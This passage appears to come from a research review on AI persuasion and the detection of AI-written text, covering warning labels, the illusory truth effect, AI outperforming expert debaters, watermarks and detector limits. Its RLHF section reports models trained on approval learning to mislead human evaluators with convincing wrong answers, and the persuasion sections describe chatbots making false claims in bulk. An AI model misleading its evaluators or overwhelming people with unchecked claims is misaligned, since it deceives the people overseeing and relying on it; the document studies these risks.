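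Other studies have found that labels change how people rate a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive if they believed an AI had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. People may rate an AI's argument lower and still change their minds. This is one reason to measure opinions directly instead of asking people how persuasive they found a message.

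Knowing that the other party is a machine can even make people easier to persuade. Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung ran experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had first said. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that participants argued less and were persuaded more when they believed their partner was an AI.

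Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. With another person, they would have defended their view and found reasons for it as they did so. Tomaino's summary gives no effect sizes, and people may care more about defending their politics than their exercise routine. But his explanation suggests why telling people they are talking to a machine might fail to protect them.

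### Warnings that reduced the influence

An "AI" label identifies the source of a message but not its aim. In the persuasion knowledge model, a customer discounts a shop assistant's compliment because she learns that the assistant earns a commission. Knowing only that the speaker is a shop assistant might not have been enough. A warning about a particular bias should therefore work better than a label, and in one recent experiment it did.

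For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works well or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Between December 2025 and January 2026, each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to change their mind while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that language models can have biases which AI companies try to correct. Two more groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The stronger warning also linked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party, with a photograph of him beside either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

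Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning, 23% less, and by 0.86 points after the stronger one, 28% less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general remark about bias did.

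People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. Tomaino's participants became easier to persuade, not harder, but in both studies the people who argued more changed their minds less. The partisan warning seems to have given people a reason to argue, while knowing they were talking to a machine took one away from Tomaino's participants. This may also help explain why warnings failed with the writing assistants, since a user completing her own essay has nobody to argue with.

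Similar evidence predates LLMs. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) showed people search results that favoured one election candidate, and undecided voters' preferences shifted by 39%. The shift was smaller when the researchers alerted people to the biased ranking.

Warnings reported to work and warnings reported to fail may differ less than the headlines suggest. In the book experiment, active persuasion moved 34.4 people in 100 compared with the neutral chatbot, and 28.6 in 100 with labels and a warning. That is a reduction of about 17%, and its margin of error easily includes the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. Telling people what a machine is promoting may typically remove a fifth or a quarter of its influence. That would be useful, but even the strongest partisan warning left nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect.

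Resisting influence also doesn't necessarily make people better informed. Democrats had read a warning that ChatGPT favoured Republicans, and Republicans had read one that it favoured Democrats. These contradictory warnings made both groups more resistant to GPT-4.1. Because GPT-4.1 was presenting the view of most economists, the people who resisted it kept more of a mistaken belief.

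## Judging fast, fluent argument

To resist a chatbot's false claims without rejecting its true ones, people have to evaluate the argument itself, which takes time. LLMs make this harder because their prose is easy to read and they produce claims much faster than anyone can check them.

### Why easy reading can feel like truth

People judge a claim partly by how easy it is to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. Ease is often a reasonable guide, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But a claim can also be easy to take in for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as the colour of the print. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause, so they may mistake a clearly printed claim for a well-supported one.

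Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones true more often than that.

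The result may not be robust. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments that also varied colour contrast. People read the clear statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published studies, the effect of contrast on belief looked less reliable than researchers had thought.

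The evidence on repetition is stronger. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had people rate how certain they were that 60 plausible but obscure statements were true or false. One false statement was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" (quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*). Participants did this three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time. Belief in the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, but belief in the others did not. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

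Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repeating a statement raises belief in it by 0.37 of a standard deviation, a small effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, by Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), giving repeated statements an average of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect was smaller after a month but still present. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions.

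This effect could also help a chatbot that keeps repeating a point in different words. Ye and colleagues found no sign that rewording a statement weakens the effect, though only 16 of their 366 estimates involved rewording.

The effect also has limits. It was 0.42 when people first encountered the statements during an unrelated task, but only 0.10, and possibly zero, when they had to judge each statement's truth straight away. For news headlines it was 0.17. When people had specific signs that a statement was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, they tended to believe it less than a new statement. A general warning that some statements might be false made no clear difference. The benefit of judging statements straight away seems to fade after about two days, which may be why Hasher's participants, who rated every statement at every session, still showed the effect two weeks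 later.

These experiments varied colour and repetition rather than the quality of the prose, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. The Czech readers usually found GPT-4o's text easier to read than a person's, but they were judging who wrote it, not whether it was true. The research on repetition suggests that readers can defend themselves by judging each claim as it arrives, but they can only do this if the claims arrive slowly enough.

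### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people unusually skilled at arguing or raising money. Their preprint appeared in June 2026 and now includes a follow-up from September. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers told them to rely on facts and evidence.

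| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from Prolific | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
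| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI therefore crossed the persuasion threshold against every group, including debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They also had good reason to try hard, because they were competing for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a bonus averaging £8.50 per conversation.

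Individual debaters did not beat AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Their method pulls unusual scores towards the average, which could hide an exceptional debater. But without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

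The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

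AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (Both figures compare the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI's average across three experiments.) Eight hours is little training compared with the debaters' average of nearly nine years in competitions, so a longer course might help more.

### Slowing the AI down

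The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, that would have taken more than eight and a half minutes.

To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to a human pace, with messages averaging 55 words and replies taking about 92 seconds. These AIs lost their lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. The AI without these limits was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited version. AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much it could write in the time, rather than from a better sense of what persuades people.

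The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. But the figures for coaching imply that it raised the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, and the slowed AI only tied with them despite making more than twice as many. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have persuaded people in other ways.

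Hackenburg and colleagues consider three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A careful reader could reasonably change her mind for either of the first two reasons, provided the claims are true and nothing important is missing, but if she is responding to the length of the list, she is not evaluating the argument.

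Slowing the AI down made it seem more human but less persuasive, which also shows that the passing threshold and the persuasion threshold can differ. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. They weren't asked to guess either, because most had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. But when they rated how human their partner seemed, they scored the slowed AI 7.5 points higher than the unrestricted one. They also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less from it, by about 12 points.

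This isn't a Turing test, so it doesn't show whether either version would have passed as a person. But it suggests that a chatbot has to be less persuasive to look human in a live chat, much as the bookselling chatbot sold fewer sponsored books when it had to hide its aim. An email or leaflet doesn't have to give up any persuasive power in this way, because the reader can't see how long it took to write.

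### Thirty-seven claims to check

If a participant spent two minutes checking each claim the AI made, the 37 claims from a 14-minute chat would take her 74 minutes. The slowed AI's 12 claims would take 24 minutes, and a coached debater's would take less than ten.

She could check a sample instead. If one claim in five is false, checking five at random gives her about a 67% chance of finding at least one false claim. Finding one would be a good reason to distrust the rest, but she still wouldn't know which of them were wrong. Checking also wouldn't reveal what the AI had left out. She could also give the whole list to another AI system, as the researchers did with their automated fact-checker. This would save most of the time, but she would have to trust the second system.

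Participants seem to have had little sense of which conversations contained falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and compared their answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The wording of the question may partly explain this, since a participant who noticed an error could have thought it was an honest mistake. The fact-checker's errors would also weaken the correlation. But inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly with changes of opinion. If people had been filtering out the false claims, the accurate ones should have been more strongly associated with both.

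Knowing the subject may have helped a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. Some of the more knowledgeable participants may have recognised weak claims without looking them up, though they may also just have heard the arguments before.

### After the conversation

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people.

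*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the newer study, 14% remained after five to ten months. The models and methods differed, so the two results can't be combined to show how the effect declines over time, but both suggest that one conversation has a lasting effect that weakens.

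How quickly the effects faded also bears on whether AI persuades by overwhelming people. Long, rapid messages may leave a reader less time to think of objections, and older research suggests that opinions formed without much thought fade sooner. If AI persuaded people this way, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, but it kept at least as large a share of its original size. This is only weak evidence that people had thought about what the AI told them, because so little of the human effect was left for comparison and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

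The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per participant compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

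The AI's lead of 14.7 pence over the canvassers is well established, with a margin of error from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The claim that the AI was about three times as effective is less precise, because the canvassers' own effect could have been as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6 pence. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they normally talk to people and can be seen and heard. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

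### More claims, less accuracy

The 2025 study helps explain why the AI persuaders of 2026 relied so heavily on facts. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) reports that the study, published in *Science* that December, involved 76,977 people in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models.

The researchers tested eight sets of instructions. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and others told it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points.

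An automated fact-checker rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when the models made more factual claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop.

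The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. In one test, the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information. It made more false claims than when it was told to supply facts, but it was no more persuasive. A model may run out of facts it can state accurately and start using ones it often gets wrong. A campaign could therefore spread a good deal of misinformation unintentionally, just by asking for the most persuasive chatbot.

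Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the result of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested. The persuasive effect would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, the number of checkable claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share of those claims from 16% to about 30%. A participant would encounter between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and would have about four times as many claims to check to find them.

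### Training that rewards convincing answers

A model can also become more convincing than accurate without anyone asking it to persuade. Developers commonly train LLMs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they will like. Developers then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. This would make the model more accurate if raters could always recognise a correct answer, but when they can't, it also rewards answers that merely look correct.

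Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which are clumsily written, so its overall approval is 70%. If the developers raise its accuracy to 70%, approval rises to 75%. If the model instead learns to write its wrong answers so well that raters approve 80% of them, approval rises to 86% while accuracy stays at 60%, so training on approval would favour better-written wrong answers over greater accuracy.

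Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on an imperfect reward taught models that answered questions and wrote computer programs to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval barely rose and sometimes fell. On the questions, their explanations were unconvincing because the training had not rewarded good ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

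The comparison shows a problem for readers as well as developers. Someone who judges an answer by how convincing its explanation is may accept a wrong answer from one model and doubt a right one from another.

The models in that study are old, but the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers later evidence on a related kind of training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the LLM generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. Separately, they trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently.

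| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks Llama's replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama imitates persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Rewarding persuasion made Llama slightly less accurate. This fits the earlier finding, although Llama was rewarded for changing opinions rather than for winning a rater's approval. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped much more, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training to show whether training for approval was the cause. Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations made it more accurate but no more persuasive. So training on persuasive material doesn't have to make a model less accurate, but no method in the table improved both persuasion and accuracy.

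### Could people end up better informed?

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that a persuader who supplies more facts might leave people knowing more, even if that was not the aim. Much ordinary campaigning is selective or misleading, so a chatbot that is right about four times in five could be an improvement on a leaflet. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. In the experiment on mistaken economic beliefs, GPT-4.1 moved people closer to what most economists think.

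Whether this happens depends partly on the model. In the 2026 study, some AI persuaders were more accurate on average than the human ones, and others were far less accurate. It also depends on what the conversation replaces. It may leave people worse informed if they would otherwise have read a careful newspaper article, but better informed if they would have heard only rumours.

At equal accuracy, an AI that makes more claims than a debater gives its listener more true claims but also more false ones. If 80% of each speaker's claims are true, an AI that makes 37 claims gives her about 30 true ones and seven false ones, while a debater who makes five gives her four true ones and one false one. The evidence suggests that she can't easily tell the true claims from the false ones, and she may not remember most of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a rapid stream of claims can leave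 people unable to work out which ones matter.

Participants' sense of having learned a lot doesn't show whether they did, because false claims produced that feeling as readily as true ones. Testing what they knew before and after would give better evidence, provided the test also counted the false beliefs they had picked up.

If listeners can't filter out the errors, the accuracy of what they hear depends mostly on the people who build and instruct the models. In other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, researchers have used chatbots both to talk people out of conspiracy theories and to talk them into such beliefs.

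## Detection software, watermarks and disclosure rules

Russell's experts learned to recognise AI writing by handling thousands of texts whose source they knew. A program can learn from far more texts, and anyone can then use it to check a message they doubt. Developers can also add a hidden watermark to a model's output, and governments can require senders to disclose that they use AI.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

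A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. To build one for AI writing, developers collect passages whose source they know and train the program to give the AI-made ones higher scores. When a user pastes in a new text, the program computes a score, often between 0 and 1, and labels the text AI-made if the score exceeds a threshold. This threshold works like the bar a human judge sets. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI-made text through.

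The leading commercial detectors work in different ways. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Pangram is a neural network that its makers repeatedly retrain on hard cases so that it flags fewer human texts as AI-written. GPTZero measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model, and how much that predictability varies across the text. Originality.ai was trained on a large collection of labelled human and AI writing.

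### Tests of the leading detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested all three on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four AI models. The table gives the worst result for each passage length across the types of writing and the models. "Missed" is the share of AI-made passages that the detector failed to flag.

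| Passage | Pangram: false alarms / missed | GPTZero: false alarms / missed | Originality.ai: false alarms / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (about 800–1,000 words) | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| News and blogs (about 200–460 words) | 0.1% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 4.5% | 0.3% / 2.1% |
| Reviews (about 80–130 words) | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.4% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Under 50 words | 2.5% / 22% | 3.3% / 44% | rejected some passages |

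These results are far better than those of most human judges. They are also somewhat inflated, because for the three longer groups Jabarian and Imas set each detector's thresholds to suit the passages they were testing. Their working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

The high miss rates for the shortest passages come from news items, and there seem to have been only nine of these per model. Without the news items, the worst miss rates are about 7% for Pangram and 20% for GPTZero. But the short test may have been too easy. One of the AI-made examples in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke, which a person would be unlikely to post as a review.

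A school that can accept very few false accusations has fewer detectors to choose from. When Jabarian and Imas capped false alarms at 0.5%, Pangram still missed less than 0.5% of AI-made passages. Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing, because changing its threshold hardly changed which human passages it flagged.

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same detectors, from June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages. Originality.ai flagged 4% of them, including 10% of the fiction. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than 1% of their passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, including about a quarter of the scientific writing.

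*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false alarms by Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human-written texts. Even with no false alarms in 495 independent passages, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, and Epoch AI's passages came from only 99 authors.

Detectors agree less often on everyday texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-made and half human-made. GPTZero labelled 118 of them differently, and 108 of those were articles that Pangram had labelled AI-made. Nobody knows which articles were AI-made, so either detector could be wrong. If both were as accurate on these articles as in controlled tests, their labels would rarely differ.

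One likely reason is that people and machines often write a text together. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written articles. After Mistral or Gemma 3 lightly polished such articles, it flagged 88% of them. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the reader wants to know. A teacher may not mind a student using AI to correct grammar, but can't tell from the label "AI" how much of the text the machine wrote.

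Checking several pieces of writing by the same person also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written essays and a university applicant submits five of them, the chance that it flags at least one is about 2.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found higher false-alarm rates for applicants than for single essays. GPTZero's false-alarm rate per essay was about ten times as high when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

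Accuracy also varies by product. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other detectors in the same test failed on every text. People can also alter a text to avoid detection, which most of the rates above don't account for.

### Why a few words are hard to judge

Many detectors average a score over a text's tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model works with. A short text has few tokens, so its average varies more by chance, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than 200 to come out 70% heads. More short human texts will therefore exceed the threshold for being flagged as AI.

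*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) gives a formula for how a detector's false-alarm rate changes with passage length. Suppose the rate is 1% on passages of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. If the average score of human writing doesn't change with length, the same threshold produces a rate of 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

They then tested Binoculars, a freely available detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The middle column shows the hit rate when each text length has its own threshold, set to allow about 5% false alarms. The last column shows the false-alarm rate when the threshold for 200 tokens is used at every length.

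| Length in tokens | Hit rate with adjusted threshold | False-alarm rate with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

Adjusting the threshold protects innocent writers from being flagged, but short texts still contain too little evidence. Binoculars catches only about one in ten AI-made passages that are ten tokens long. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should return "insufficient evidence" when a text is too short to judge.

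The commercial detectors did much better than this on passages under 50 words, so the weakness is partly in the free tools. But a dating-app message or a six-word reply may contain nothing that shows whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Hiding a signal in the words

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer adds as the model writes, so detecting it doesn't depend on noticing the AI's natural style. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the preceding token to sort the possible next ones into a "green" list and a "red" list. The sorting looks random, but anyone with the secret key can repeat it. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing odd, since there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence.

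To check a text, the detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, a person who knows nothing of the lists will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200. The detector computes how far the actual count, G, lies above the expected one in a text of T tokens:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A count of 130 gives z ≈ 4.2, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach by chance. In a text of 20 tokens, the same share of green tokens means a count of 13, which about 13% of human texts would reach. A watermark therefore also needs a reasonably long text and some freedom of wording, because a model can't favour green tokens when only one answer is correct.

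Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test on news articles in which this kind of watermark caught 99.8% of AI-made texts with a 1% false-alarm rate. But a watermark identifies only text from models that carry it. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that all the major models would need one, since people could otherwise avoid it by choosing a model without it. People can also download many capable models for free and run them without a watermark. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

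### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well the best possible detector could do if AI writing became very similar to human writing. They expressed the answer as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-made text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-made one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. AUROC also equals the share of correct answers in a side-by-side choice, so the even-handed judge from the earlier examples has an AUROC of about 0.64.

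Total variation distance (TV) measures how much human and AI writing differ. It is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its hit rate, the share of AI texts it labels as AI, and its false-alarm rate, the share of human texts it labels as AI. TV is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector's hit rate can therefore never exceed its false-alarm rate plus TV. Plotting the highest possible hit rate against every false-alarm rate and measuring the area under the line gives the limit:

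AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.3, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. If TV is 0.1, it is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, a little better than guessing. The limit is severe for anyone who must avoid false accusations. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, even the best possible detector could catch at most 31% of AI-made texts in the first case and 11% in the second.

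The formula is a theorem, but it doesn't give the size of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve. In support, they estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrote more like people than smaller ones did. Measuring TV directly for real texts is extremely difficult because there are so many possible texts.

Recent detector tests suggest that the total variation distance (TV) between human writing and ordinary AI writing is still large. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every passage written from a simple prompt and flagged no human ones, which is possible only if TV is close to 1 for passages of that kind and length. One reason may be that companies train chatbots to be helpful assistants, which gives them a recognisable style. TV can be smaller when a model imitates a particular writer or when the text is short, since a short text has less room for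 differences. Watermarks are designed to increase TV.

### One message or a whole account

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that the limit is less discouraging when a detector can examine more than one text. The formula still holds, but TV now measures the distance between whole collections of texts. If human and AI writing differ at all, this distance approaches 1 as the collections grow. Their example is a Twitter account, which may have hundreds of posts.

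The table shows how quickly weak evidence adds up if TV is 0.1 for a single message, the messages are independent and all come from the same source, and scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Messages | AUROC of the best detector | Correct verdicts in a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 90% |
| 400 | above 0.999 | 99% |

The number of messages needed to tell AI writing from human writing grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

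In experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues also found that detection improved with more text. In one, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the bell-curve assumptions, doubling the evidence would raise it only to about 0.81. Other detectors may not improve by the same amount, but the direction of the change fits the theory.

Real accounts don't meet the assumptions exactly. Posts on the same subject tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less evidence than an independent post would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their mathematics to cover this and found that detection remains possible but requires more posts. An account is harder to classify when its owner writes some posts and a chatbot writes the others, because there is no single source to identify.

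This gives a platform a large advantage over its users. Someone who gets a short message from a stranger has one text to judge, while the platform can examine everything the stranger's account has posted. Even the woman who receives 200 AI-made messages in a year can't combine them if they come from different senders. A forum should therefore be able to identify long-running accounts, like the ones in the Zurich experiment, more easily than any single reader can.

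### AI models as judges

A reader could also ask a general-purpose LLM whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each judge saw a pair of transcripts and had to pick the one in which both speakers were human.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
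|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | about the same | about the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The best LLMs did much better than people, but a persona prompt misled them too. They seem to have relied partly on whether a speaker seemed human, which is what a persona changes. GPTZero measures statistical patterns in the wording, and the persona made little difference to its results.

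The opposite happened with ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. Both LLMs identified it every time, while GPTZero was right in only 59% of cases, because ELIZA's hand-written replies lack the patterns of LLM text. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of an LLM detector than an AI detector. Combining the two methods might therefore work better than using either alone.

GPTZero's 89% accuracy also depended on having a human conversation for comparison. Its accuracy fell to 77% when it judged conversations one at a time. The strongest judges were newer than the chatbots they judged, so they may have been trained on those chatbots' writing. They might do worse against a model of their own generation.

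General-purpose models were much worse at judging speech. Li and colleagues gave their recordings to nine AI models that can process audio. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the human listeners. Two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine voice, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine. Several models tended to answer "human" instead. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human conversations but only 27% of those with a speech system.

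Li and colleagues then trained a model for the task. It rated each recording on 18 features, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and then used those ratings to classify it. It was right 96% of the time, and 97% on recordings from three other collections. The recordings evidently contained enough information, but the general-purpose models failed to use it.

Researchers have also tested whether software can detect influence, regardless of who wrote the text. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs whether texts were persuasive. The human texts came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on r/changemyview. The same four models had also rewritten the persuasive texts in several ways. The researchers scored the models' answers with F1, a measure that rewards catching persuasive texts and penalises flagging neutral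 ones.

Compared with the human originals, F1 was about 5% higher when an LLM had made the persuasion stronger and about 20% lower when it had made the persuasion subtler. The pattern was similar in six languages. These judges included small and older models, so newer ones may do better. The study didn't measure whether the subtler texts changed anyone's mind. If they persuaded fewer people, as the concealed bookselling chatbot did, missing them would matter less.

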